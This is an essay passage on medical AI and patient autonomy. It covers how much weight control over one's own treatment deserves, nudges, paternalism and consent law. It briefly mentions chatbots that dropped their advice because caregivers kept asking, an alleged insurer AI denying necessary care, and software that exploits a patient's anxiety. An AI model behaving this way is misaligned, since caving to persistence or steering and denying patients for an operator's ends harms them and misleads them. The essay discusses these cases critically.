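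The table shows what each view recommends for those two programmes and for a third that takes away all her say but gives her six extra QALYs. It uses a threshold of five QALYs.

| View | Gains 0.3, loses half her say | Gains 0.3, loses all her say | Gains 6, loses all her say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent weight | Join | Join | Join |
| Finite weight (w = 0.4) | Join | Decline | Join |
| Threshold (5 QALYs) | Decline | Decline | Join |
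| Absolute priority | Decline | Decline | Decline |

Each view has a case that it can't easily explain. If agency has no independent weight, it is hard to say what the bookkeeper's husband does wrong when he secretly crushes a statin into her porridge. If she never finds out and the tablets help her, she has lost nothing that counts on this view. A defender could reply that such secrets tend to come out and destroy trust, but most people would think he had wronged her even if she could never find out.

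A finite weight becomes alarming when someone uses it to compare different people. If the bookkeeper's entire say over her heart medicines is worth 0.4 QALYs, or 146 days of full health, it would be right to take it all away from her to give 147 strangers one extra day of full health each. A fixed weight can also justify a long series of small losses. Suppose she hands over 50 decisions one at a time, each for a large enough health gain. She may value the last decision she has left far more than she valued the first, but a fixed w would not reflect this.

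A threshold would protect her from the 147 strangers, but it requires a sharp cutoff. If the cutoff were five QALYs, a gain of 5.1 would always justify taking over her decision and a gain of 4.9 never would, regardless of how much say she lost in each case. Laws often use cutoffs like this, as with the voting age, because a clear rule is easier to apply. That is a good reason for a hospital to adopt a threshold, but it doesn't show that anything important changes at five QALYs.

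Giving agency absolute priority over health is hard to defend when the loss of agency is tiny. The bookkeeper would have to turn down six healthy years to avoid letting a program round her dose to the nearest tablet. It is also hard to defend when either choice could reduce her agency. A stroke could leave her unable to make any decisions, so someone who wanted her to have as much agency as possible over her lifetime might force her to take the statin.

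The Kantian view avoids that conclusion because it does not treat autonomy as something to maximise. Darwall imagines that you could shock someone out of interfering with a neighbour by interfering with a third person in exactly the same way. There is one interference whatever you do, but your victim would have a claim against you, so you still have a reason not to interfere.

The best answer depends on who is deciding. When the bookkeeper decides for herself whether to join the programme, a finite weight on control fits best. People give up control for other benefits whenever they board a plane, and she can set w according to how much she cares about control. She may care about making her own decisions for reasons beyond her own benefit, just as the environmentalists Darwall describes work for results they won't live to see.

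The Kantian claim concerns what other people may do to her, which is different from giving w a very large value. It would be strange for her to turn down six healthy years out of respect for her own right to choose. But the claim matters when an insurer or a hospital wants to choose w for her, and then the sum alone can't justify overruling her.

### Can a person defer and still be autonomous?

The bookkeeper may give up agency over her tablets without giving up autonomy. In 1988 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and accept them or try to change them. On this account, someone who joins a monastery because he wants its discipline is not less autonomous just because the abbot tells him when to get up.

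Suppose the bookkeeper knows that she puts off medical decisions, worries about them for months and then does whatever her sister did. If she thinks this over and asks the AI to manage her heart medicines, she is governing her life by her own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being an autonomous person from being autonomous in a particular matter. She remains an autonomous person even though she no longer controls the dose, and she chose to hand that matter over.

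This is a good reply to the claim that deference is always servile, but it doesn't cover people who defer out of habit. Kant complained in 1784 that people find it convenient to have a doctor decide their diet and save them the effort. On Dworkin's account, people can't claim that they chose to rely on an AI if they have never thought about whether to, or if they don't know that their doctor is just passing on its answer.

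The reply also depends on what happens later. The bookkeeper might be glad of the programme at 58 and hate it at 63. Her staying is some evidence that she still wants it, but only if she can leave. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He knew what the temptation would be, and his sailors would untie him once the ship had passed. But someone who hands over her medical decisions for life can't know which of her later objections will be passing temptations and which will be good reasons.

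Even a right to leave may be worth little if she loses the ability to use it. After the AI has made all her health choices for ten years, she may no longer know enough to judge whether it is serving her well. Her clinic could help by showing her once a year what the AI has decided, what the alternatives were and how to take back control.

Finally, the argument applies only to the person who made the choice. A thousand patients may each exercise autonomy by freely joining the programme, but their choices do not justify enrolling the next patient without asking her.

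### A separate penalty for lost options

An AI can also reduce a person's options without forcing her to do anything. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI built to give people what they want will tend to narrow what they want, because simpler goals are easier to satisfy. They are mainly concerned with future systems far more intelligent than people, but they also try to express the value of agency in a formula, which few others have attempted.

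Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. Each of a person's goals gets a value, which depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Her total agency is the sum of these values. An AI that maximised this sum might eliminate several goals to greatly improve one. To prevent this, they multiply the new value of any goal that loses value by a penalty factor, ζ (zeta), which lowers it further. The AI then adds how well the person would rate each action to the penalised sum for everyone the action affects, and picks the action with the highest total.

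Suppose a woman has three goals worth 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10. An action would change their values to 9, 1 and 1. The plain sum rises to 11, so an AI that used it would count this as an improvement. With ζ at 0.2, the new score is 9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 9.4, which is below 10, so the agency term counts against the action.

But the formula fails in the case it was designed for. If another action changed the values to 11, 0 and 0, the penalty would multiply zero, and the score would still be 11. An AI using this formula would score higher by destroying her other two goals than by damaging them. Basing the penalty on how much value each goal loses would fix this. If the formula subtracted one extra point for every point lost, damaging the two goals would score 11 − 3 = 8, and destroying them would score 11 − 5 = 6.

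Mitelut and colleagues also simulated how advice might narrow a person's choices. A simulated person chose 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. At first, random influences changed how much the person valued each option, and the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option seemed most valuable and slightly raised its value each time. Each nudge was only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but the person ended up choosing one option almost exclusively.

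Such small nudges can have a large effect because they push in the same direction, while random influences mostly cancel out. The typical total of random changes grows with the square root of their number, so 10,000 of them add up to roughly 100 times the size of one. If the nudges always favour the same option, 10,000 of them, each 1/200 the size of a random change, add up to 50 times the size of one random change, or about half the random total. When the AI used only the person's original values, without updating them, the narrowing was weaker but still happened. Strictly limiting how far the AI could change an option's value preserved more of the choices.

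The simulation shows how advice could narrow people's choices, but doesn't show that it does. Mitelut and colleagues assumed that each recommendation changes what people value, and their simulated person had no friends, doctors or taste for variety to counteract this. The person also ended up with more reward than before the AI gave advice. Having fewer choices therefore counts as a loss only if options have value apart from the rewards they bring, and people disagree about whether they do.

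One objection to the separate penalty is that agency is one human value among others. An AI that really understood what people value would already know that they like to have options, so a separate term would count agency twice. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection and reply that an AI would probably learn only a rough substitute for agency, and that people are poor judges of their own loss of control because they can feel in control when they are not.

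That reply is a good reason to monitor agency separately, but not to rank it above everything else. Mitelut and colleagues allow for a penalty on lost agency so severe that no economic gain could outweigh it, which would bring back the problems of absolute priority. Their definition also makes it less clear that health and agency conflict. A heart attack could end the bookkeeper's career and her hill walks, so taking a statin she didn't choose might leave her with more options than choosing to refuse it.

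### What people choose

Experiments can measure how much people want to keep control, though few concern health. In *Autonomy or Guidance* (2026), Wiesenfeld and Nov asked members of the public about four kinds of advice on health and money. Some kinds prioritized the best outcome and restricted the user's choice. Another, "complete agency", gave only information, and "guided agency" added a recommendation. People consistently rejected the restrictive kinds. They preferred information alone from an AI, but wanted a recommendation as well from a human expert.

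If patients feel the same way, the bookkeeper might want her clinic's software to show her the risks and her doctor to tell her what to do. But these preferences are about imagined advice. *Autonomy or Guidance* itself notes, in a passage quoted in *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, that many people keep using AI systems that make decisions for them.

Control mattered much less in experiments about money. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked 211 British adults to imagine investing part of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. Each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and either made the decision or left the final say to the participant. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The return explained 20% to 26% of the variation in their answers, while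 control explained 1% to 2%. In a second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest, and control made no significant difference.

The result was different for dating. Another 210 people imagined that an algorithm or a human matchmaker would find them a date, with an accuracy of 75% or 95%. Accuracy explained 8% to 10% of the variation in their answers, and control explained 13% to 15%. People preferred whichever one left them the final say. The average answer was 5.55, clearly in the algorithm's favour, when only the algorithm did so, and 2.22 when only the matchmaker did.

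Part of the contrast between money and dating may come from the numbers Schaap and Bosse chose. A return of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, while the two levels of accuracy were much closer together. In the experiment with real money, the better return was also worth only 18 pence more. Still, it makes sense that people want more control over whom they meet than over how someone invests their money. Some medical decisions, such as the dose of a tablet, may be like investments, and others, such as the pianist's choice between his hands and an extra year, may be more like dating, but the experiments did not test this.

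*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures how much people value control for its own sake. This is hard to measure, since people may keep control simply because they expect to earn more that way. In the experiment, one player could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to a partner. Whoever held the right chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely but cost money. The first player stated the lowest effort by the partner at which they would hand over the right. This identified two gambles that the player treated as equally good, one with the decision right and one without it.

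The players later put a cash value on the same two gambles, with no decision right attached to either. On average, they valued the gamble that came from handing over the right about 17% more. Players who cared only about money would have valued the two equally, so these players had been willing to give up roughly that much to make the decision themselves.

This figure can't serve as the bookkeeper's w. A person who would give up 17% of a small gamble to stay in control needn't be willing to give up 17% of her next 30 years, or about five years of life. Some players may also have enjoyed the power that the decision right gave them over their partner's earnings, and a patient choosing her own tablets has no such power over anyone else.

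Other experiments suggest that people are reluctant to hand over decisions to humans as well as to AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could earn money. Participants delegated too little to both an AI and a human, even after learning that each performed better than they did, though they were more willing to delegate to the AI. In a bargaining study, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), users tended to prefer an AI that advised them over one that acted for them, although advice took more mental effort to use.

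People don't always want control, however. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) offered people a menu of investments and let them choose or leave the choice to someone else. Those who had to think about what they would choose were more willing to give the choice away. This matters in medicine, where choosing often means reading about side effects while ill and frightened. The desire for control also varies with culture. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* (2025) found that many people across countries prefer to choose even when it brings them no practical benefit, but that preferences differed sharply among the nine countries it covered.

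These findings are useful for designing medical AI. If most patients want information from software and a recommendation from a doctor, a clinic has a good reason to offer that arrangement first. The findings also help show what people lose when someone else decides for them. But they can't settle how much control a person ought to have, because people's stated preferences depend on the design of the study, on whether they have had to think about the choice, and perhaps on what they are used to.

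Even a stable preference shared by nearly all patients would not decide the moral question. If 95% were happy to let an AI choose their medicines, the other 5% would still have the same claim to decide for themselves. A majority that large in favour of keeping control would likewise be no reason to stop the bookkeeper from letting an AI decide for her.

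## When may others steer or compel a patient for the patient's own good?

If the bookkeeper's right to decide about her tablets is a claim against other people, then her husband, her clinic and her insurer need a justification for overriding it. Mill's harm principle rules out the most obvious one, her own good. Under it, society may use legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion against a competent adult only to stop him from harming other people. Mill writes that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant."

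The principle still allows others to reason with a person, persuade him or plead with him, but not to compel him or make him suffer for refusing. Mill denies that this is selfish indifference, and wants people to do more for one another's good. An AI may therefore argue with the bookkeeper about statins for as long as she will listen, but the clinic may not fine her for saying no.

Mill himself makes an exception for the man on the broken bridge, who may not know of the danger. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory of soft paternalism around such cases. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he considers the worry that a state which often knows people's interests better than they do might treat them as parents treat children. He answers that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or briefly, to find out whether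 it is (quoted in Arneson, *Mill versus Paternalism*, 1980). On this view, a risk that an adult voluntarily accepts for herself is never a good reason for a criminal ban, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* (2005).

Feinberg accepts that choices can be more or less voluntary, and he requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is greater or harder to reverse. A doctor can accept a quick "no" to a statin, because the bookkeeper can change her mind next month. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion and will die tonight without it, the doctor should check much more carefully that the patient understands.

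AI could help with such checks. In *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, Hofmann (2026) considers the objection that a health app can't tell whether its user is choosing autonomously, and replies that AI can test whether people understand the key facts before they decide. If the bookkeeper tells the clinic's software that a statin is for infections, it can correct her and then let her choose. On Feinberg's view, being better than her at choosing medicines would give an AI no further power over her.

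### The case for going further

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from evidence that people often fail to do what they want. For example, many employees never join a pension scheme, but more of them save when employers enrol them automatically and let them leave easily. Thaler and Sunstein call automatic enrolment a nudge, which they define as any way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The pharmacy nudges the bookkeeper when it posts her statins unless she declines them.

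Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable, because someone has to present the options in some way. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that this proves less than it seems to. An employer can enrol staff or leave them out by default, but it can also make them choose. A clinic can ask the bookkeeper whether she wants the tablets and wait for an answer. Koralus accepts that nobody has enough attention to decide everything this way. Sunstein's argument therefore works well for the many small settings in a hospital's software, but it is a poor reason to set a default for a tablet she may take every day for 30 years.

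Julian Savulescu, a philosopher with medical training, defended a more open kind of influence in 1995. He thinks doctors should form a view of what is best for the patient, all things considered, and argue for it, instead of listing the facts and leaving the patient to choose. But they must not force treatment on a patient who still refuses. Savulescu called this "rational non-interventional paternalism", though it is hardly paternalism on the definition used here, since nobody interferes. One advantage is that the patient can argue back and show that the doctor is wrong. An AI that argued this way would have to change its recommendation when the bookkeeper gave it a good reason, but not, as the chatbots did with persistent caregivers, just because she kept asking.

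In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that such methods leave too many people to harm themselves. After decades of warnings and taxes, about 20% of American adults still smoked, and Conly thinks most of them wished they didn't. Almost anyone would grab a friend's arm if he were about to drink antifreeze, thinking it was a sports drink, and wouldn't listen. Conly thinks many everyday mistakes are similar, and would ban cigarettes and make restaurants serve smaller portions. She argues that nudges are "the worst of both worlds" because they manipulate people and still leave them free to smoke.

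Conly does not want the government to choose people's goals for them. The aim is to stop people from defeating their own goals, and coercion has to meet four conditions:

1. The activity really is opposed to the person's own long-term ends.
2. Coercion works. It must reduce the activity, and this must bring about the further benefit, such as better health.
3. The benefits are greater than the costs, including the psychological costs.
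4. Coercion is the most efficient way to prevent the activity, with the greatest margin of benefits over costs.

Under the last condition, coercion need not be a last resort. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin once argued that society must use a method that leaves people free if one exists, even at great expense. Conly disagrees, partly because some people would rather have one firm rule than constant nagging.

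Conly's clearest example is New York City's ban on adding trans fats to restaurant food. Women who get an extra 2% of their calories from these fats have 23% more heart disease. The city first tried a year of education, but about half of the restaurants kept using trans fats. After the ban, fewer than 2% did. Hardly anyone wanted trans fats for their own sake, and food tasted and cost the same without them.

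### Would an accurate AI meet Conly's conditions?

A rule that everyone with the bookkeeper's level of risk must take a statin would be much harder to justify than the trans-fat ban. The ban applied to restaurants and didn't force diners to consume anything. It also removed something that almost nobody valued, whereas the bookkeeper has a reason to refuse the tablets if she dreads aching legs. Her refusal then serves her own ends, so compelling her would fail the first condition.

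An AI could try to exempt people like her by predicting who is refusing by mistake, but even a very accurate one might often compel the wrong people. Suppose 1,000 patients refuse a statin. Of these, 100 have misunderstood it and would take it if they understood it, while the other 900 understand it and don't want it. If the AI classifies 90% of each group correctly, it will identify 90 patients who are mistaken and 90 who are not, so half of the people it compels will be people who refused because of their own values. If 500 of the 1,000 had misunderstood, that share would fall to 10%. So the AI's accuracy can't justify compulsion unless we also know how common mistakes are among people who refuse.

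The second condition requires evidence of better health, not just of good advice. Compulsion would have to get the bookkeeper to take the tablets, and the tablets would have to make people like her healthier. Statins might meet this condition, because researchers have tested them in large trials, but many AI recommenders would not. In the Kenyan trial, for example, AI advice improved officers' notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures.

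Under the third condition, the drawbacks would include monitoring whether she takes the tablets, perhaps with blood tests or a bottle cap that records each opening. Some patients might avoid the clinic altogether. Conly would weigh any loss of privacy against the benefits and stop the monitoring if it did more harm than good.

According to Koralus, steering people with AI on a large scale could also suppress the learning that happens when many people make their own judgements and adapt to the results. Froomkin and colleagues' worry about doctors who always follow an AI applies here too, because a clinic that made all its patients take the same drug would learn little about other treatments. Researchers could still run trials, but they would have to think of the alternatives themselves. Koralus would rather have AI ask people good questions than steer them to an answer.

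A better AI may also make it harder to meet the fourth condition. A system that could identify the bookkeeper's mistake could also explain it to her, answer her worries and suggest a lower dose if her legs ached. The better it did this, the fewer people would benefit from compulsion. Conly could reply that smokers have heard the explanations and still smoke. That is a fair reply about addiction, but it is much weaker for a patient who has never had a good conversation about her tablets.

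#### Power and respect

Critics fear that a government able to coerce people for their own good will abuse that power. Conly replies that every law can be abused, and that people accept laws anyway because laws do more good than harm. She adds that everyone reasons badly in much the same ways, so faulty reasoning gives no group a claim to rule over others. In her view, people need an elected government that may protect them from themselves.

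AI weakens both parts of this reply. The bookkeeper can't vote out her insurer or the company that built its software. And if an AI didn't share people's weaknesses, its owners could claim the special competence that Conly says no group has.

An insurer may also call a decision medical when its purpose is to save money. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a class action alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an AI program to deny patients medically necessary care after illness or injury. If the allegation is true, the denials were not paternalism, because they did not serve the patients. But a patient who hears only that a treatment "is not recommended" can't easily tell whether the advice protects her or the insurer's budget.

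According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians hold that overruling an adult's decision is disrespectful even when it helps her, because it treats her as a mere means to her own good. Conly answers that leaving people to suffer for errors that everyone makes isn't respectful. Her answer is persuasive for the friend with the antifreeze, who will be grateful later. It doesn't justify compelling the 90 patients in the example who understood the statin and refused it, because they made no error.

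### From the order of a list to compulsion

An AI system can influence a patient long before anyone compels her. Hofmann argues that "algorithmic paternalism" can take all the traditional forms of paternalism, from nudges to overriding what people want. He considers its most distinctive feature to be the apparent absence of a "pater", or father, whom the patient can question or hold accountable. That absence is partly an illusion, because somebody bought the system, chose its goal and set its defaults, but the patient may not know who did.

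The table shows the first step that would be objectionable on each view if the clinic or insurer tried to influence the bookkeeper, who is competent and knows the facts. The steps are, in sequence, the order of options, defaults, personalised prompts, insurance discounts, withheld alternatives and compulsion. The table applies these writers' arguments to her case, which none of them discussed.

| View | First objection |
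|---|---|
| Savulescu | Defaults, if they replace argument |
| Thaler and Sunstein | Prompts that are hidden or manipulative |
| Mill and Feinberg | Insurance penalties meant to make her comply |
| Conly | No step in itself, but coercion must meet the four conditions |

**The order of options** is the hardest influence to avoid, because a list has to begin somewhere. Wording can also influence a patient's choice. On the invented figures for the statin, an AI could tell the bookkeeper that the tablets cut her risk of a heart attack by 30%, or that 97 out of 100 people who take them get no such benefit. Both statements are true, but the first makes the tablets sound more worthwhile. The AI can reduce this influence by giving her the plain numbers, which are ten heart attacks per 100 people without the tablets and seven with them.

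**Defaults.** A default works partly because people tend to leave things as they are. That tendency is no reason to think the tablets are good for them, so Savulescu's argument doesn't support the default. Thaler and Sunstein would accept it if the patient could easily opt out, and Sunstein would also want the clinic to be open about it. Openness may not make the default much less effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it to influence them.

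**Personalised prompts.** The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word "hypernudge" for steering tailored to each person with large amounts of data. If the bookkeeper asks for a reminder at eight each morning, the prompt helps her do what she has decided. It is different if the software detects that she gives in when she is anxious and sends her a message about widowed husbands late on Sunday night. One useful test is whether the method would work equally well for a bad treatment. If so, it isn't working by giving her reasons. Koralus notes that some researchers find no evidence that nudges work once they correct for unpublished studies, so the danger may be smaller than critics fear. But that research covered older nudges, and AI can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work.

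**Insurance discounts.** A discount can amount to a penalty. An insurer that charges £100 a month could cut the price to £80 for people who follow the AI, or raise it to £120 and give those people a "discount" back to £100. If the bookkeeper refuses, she pays £20 a month more than people who accept under either scheme, but only the second raises her bill above what she paid before. Mill would object to the second scheme if its purpose was to make her take the tablets. Conly doubts that making a choice unaffordable differs morally from banning it, which is a good reason to judge a discount by what refusing would cost this patient. The insurer might also argue that the £20 covers her higher risk, but that argument isn't paternalistic and needs separate evidence.

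**Withheld alternatives.** A doctor can't describe every possible treatment, so some selection is reasonable. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a way to tell when a loss of options is serious. They count an option among a person's best if no other available option is at least as good for all her aims and better for at least one. They permit removing options only if she still has, for each of her best options, one that is at least as good for every aim.

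The pianist, for example, cares about how long he lives and whether he can play. Treatment A gives him six years without playing, and treatment B gives him five years with it. A is better for one aim and B for the other, so both are among his best options. A third treatment, C, would give him four years with playing, which is worse than B. By this test, he would lose nothing if the AI left out C. If it left out B, no remaining option would be as good for both his aims. But suppose he could have C at home, while B required months in hospital. If he also cares about being at home, C is one of his best options too. The AI can safely drop an option only if it has a complete account of what he cares about, so it should let him see every option.

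This condition is necessary but not sufficient. London and Heidari consider it deception to control what a person knows so that she chooses the option you prefer. Feinberg would object similarly, since people can't voluntarily reject an option they have never heard of.

**Compulsion.** London and Heidari think that overriding a competent adult for her own good is justified only if all of the following are true:

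- You know what she would choose if she were well informed and had thought about it.
- She is missing a fact that would change her choice.
- You can't tell her in time for her to choose for herself.
- The burden you put on her doesn't outweigh the risk to her.

Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the wrong train. His friend may drag him off it, but may not stop the whole train or injure him.

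A medical device could sometimes meet these conditions. Suppose a man means to enter 4 units into his insulin pump but types 40, a dose that could kill him. The pump's records show that he never takes so much, and a short delay would do him little harm. Usually the pump can prompt him to check the number, so it should do that before it blocks the dose. If low blood sugar has left him too confused to answer, the pump may block the dose.

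The bookkeeper's statin fails the test because there is plenty of time to talk to her. A more accurate AI would not change that. It could make the clinic surer of what she would choose if she knew more, but that is only one of the conditions. London and Heidari also warn that AI systems will often misjudge people's values, and say paternalism should be rare. They are more comfortable with limits people set for themselves, such as software that stops them sending messages while drunk.

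London and Heidari disagree most with Conly about people who know the facts and still act against their own aims. They would not allow anyone to force a well-informed smoker to quit. Conly would, and can fairly object that the smokers who most need a limit may never set one for themselves. Someone who accepts Conly's view about cigarettes still has to show that patients who refuse an AI's advice are usually acting against their own aims in this way, which is usually not true for preference-sensitive treatments.

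### Seat belts, vaccines and psychiatric treatment

Most countries already compel people to do some things for the sake of health, so a defender of compulsory AI advice might ask how it differs. The answer depends on what justifies each existing rule.

Seat belt laws are the best precedent, because they are justified mainly by the wearer's own good. Someone without a seat belt can injure other people in a crash, and her treatment costs money, but few people would exempt a driver who was alone and paid her own medical bills. If the cost of treatment counted as harm to others, almost any unhealthy habit would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another defence, that people might agree in advance to such a law because they know they give too little weight to future benefits.

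That defence might cover an AI rule that imposed an equally small burden, such as a pause before a patient confirms an unusual dose of insulin, but it doesn't cover everything an AI might recommend. A statin enters the body every day, may cause aches, and suits some people better than others, whereas a seat belt is a minor nuisance that ends with the journey and protects nearly everyone in the same way. People who agree to a seat belt law also know what the rule is, but someone who had to follow an AI would be agreeing to advice that nobody had yet given.

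The main justification for compulsory vaccination is preventing harm to others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the United States Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, relying largely on the state's power to protect the public from disease. The same argument works for measles, but not for tetanus, which people catch through contaminated wounds, not from one another. If an AI correctly predicted that a patient with tuberculosis would infect his neighbours, the danger to them could justify isolating him under the harm principle, and the forecast would be evidence of that danger. This argument does not apply to the bookkeeper's heart disease, because nobody can catch it from her.

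One justification for treating people without consent under mental health law is that severe illness can leave them unable to make the decision, which a soft paternalist could accept. Another is danger to other people. But the law doesn't always require incapacity or danger to others. The Mental Health Act 1983, which covers England and Wales, has allowed doctors to detain some patients for their own health or safety, and to treat their mental disorder even if they can decide for themselves. That is hard paternalism, and many critics think it discriminates against people with mental illness, since a competent patient with heart disease may refuse life-saving treatment.

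When a patient lacks the capacity to make a decision, someone else must make it, and an accurate AI could help that person decide well. But neither a psychiatric diagnosis nor disagreement with an AI establishes incapacity. If a clinic treated every refusal of good advice as a sign of incapacity, patients would have a right to decide only when they agreed with the advice.

An English court faced a similar problem in 1993. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. He had gangrene in his foot, and a surgeon put his chance of survival at 15% unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C refused. He also falsely believed that he had had a great international career in medicine. The judge asked whether C could take in the information about the amputation, believe it and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that C could, and forbade the hospital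 to amputate without C's written consent. C survived with less drastic treatment. A better forecast than the surgeon's might have helped C decide, but the judge would still have had to determine whether C was capable of making the decision.

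## What must patients be told before AI guides their care?

C could weigh the risk of keeping his leg because the surgeon had told him what it was. Even a competent patient can't make an informed choice if her doctor leaves out relevant information. Courts disagree about who decides what is relevant, and their answer can determine whether a doctor has to mention that an AI was involved.

Suppose the bookkeeper has a lung scan because of a cough that won't go away. An AI marks a small spot and estimates an 8% chance of cancer (an invented figure). A radiologist checks the spot and agrees. Her doctor recommends a biopsy, in which a specialist removes a little tissue with a needle. The doctor warns her that the needle could make her lung collapse but doesn't mention the AI.

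### Three legal tests

Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients what a reasonable doctor would tell them. Roughly half of US states use some version of this standard. To win a case, the bookkeeper would usually need another doctor to testify that competent doctors mention the AI in this situation. If few of them do, her own doctor has met the standard by saying nothing. The standard therefore depends on the habits doctors form while a technology is new. If radiologists' professional bodies told their members to disclose AI, however, a doctor who stayed silent might soon fall below the standard.

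The reasonable-patient standard comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1972. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when the surgeon William Spence operated on his back in 1959. Spence had not told him that such operations carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the day after the operation and within hours was paralysed from the waist down. He only partly recovered. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment, even if doctors do not customarily disclose it.

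The risk of a collapsed lung clearly passes this test, but the use of AI may not. The radiologist has checked the spot, and many reasonable people would have the biopsy however it was found. The use of AI would probably pass if the radiologist had seen nothing worrying and the doctor had relied on the AI alone. A reasonable person would want to know about that disagreement, because she might prefer to wait three months and have another scan.

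Under *Canterbury*, the bookkeeper would also have to prove that a reasonable person in her position would have refused the biopsy if properly informed, and that she suffered the harm she wasn't warned about. Most people would still have the biopsy if they were told that an AI had found a spot and a radiologist had confirmed it. So she would probably lose, even if a court agreed that the doctor should have told her about the AI.

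The particular-patient standard also requires doctors to disclose what matters to the individual patient, even if it wouldn't matter to most people. The UK Supreme Court adopted it in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Women with diabetes had a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because the baby was unlikely to suffer serious harm and most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was deprived of oxygen for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy. The court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

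If the bookkeeper has told her doctor that she no longer trusts AI systems because one gave her sister a false alarm, the doctor has a strong reason under *Montgomery* to mention the AI. An American court might reach the same result by counting her history as part of her "position", but *Montgomery* makes the duty explicit.

*Montgomery* also requires doctors to tell patients about reasonable alternatives. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that professional opinion determines which alternatives are reasonable. So in Britain, if the AI had recommended another scan in three months but the doctor thought waiting was unsafe and responsible colleagues agreed, the doctor might not have to mention that option.

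### Does the AI's role itself matter?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar Glenn Cohen thinks that American doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped form a recommendation. He sees a stronger case for a duty to disclose in a few situations: the patient asks about AI, the system is especially opaque, it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or the hospital uses it to save money rather than to improve patients' health. Even then, he is not certain that courts would require disclosure.

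Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reads *Canterbury* more broadly. The note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan found no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that a reasonable patient would consider this significant, and that courts already treat who makes a medical judgement as relevant when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, or when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere to be read.

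The note therefore proposes an "Algorithmic Disclosure Rule". Doctors would have to tell patients about the AI when it was more than a background tool and played a meaningful part in the diagnosis or the choice of treatment, but they would not have to explain how it works. Patients would not gain a right to veto the AI's use or to receive care only from humans.

Whether Cohen or Rodriguez is right depends largely on whether a medical AI is more like a reference book or another doctor. Doctors don't list the articles they have read before recommending a biopsy. But if a stranger had read the bookkeeper's scan and her doctor had only passed on the answer, she would have been mistaken about whose judgement she was trusting. Many systems fall between the two. For example, an AI that only sets the order in which radiologists read scans makes no diagnosis, but a patient it puts last may wait days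 longer for hers. Rodriguez would need to specify whether setting that order counts as a meaningful part.

The MRI example also shows a gap in the law. Consent law developed around patients deciding whether to have a treatment, but the woman in the example has no treatment to agree to, because her doctor has told her that she is well. Disclosure would still help her, because she could ask whether a radiologist had also read the scan, or get a second opinion. If she later became ill, she would know to ask what had gone wrong. These are good reasons for a duty of honesty, but it is hard to base a lawsuit about consent on them.

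### What patients say they want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 72% said it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them about using AI in their care. The table shows how many thought a provider should tell them about particular uses.

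| Use of AI | Should tell me | Need not | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes at an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

About 53% also said they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more. Only 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

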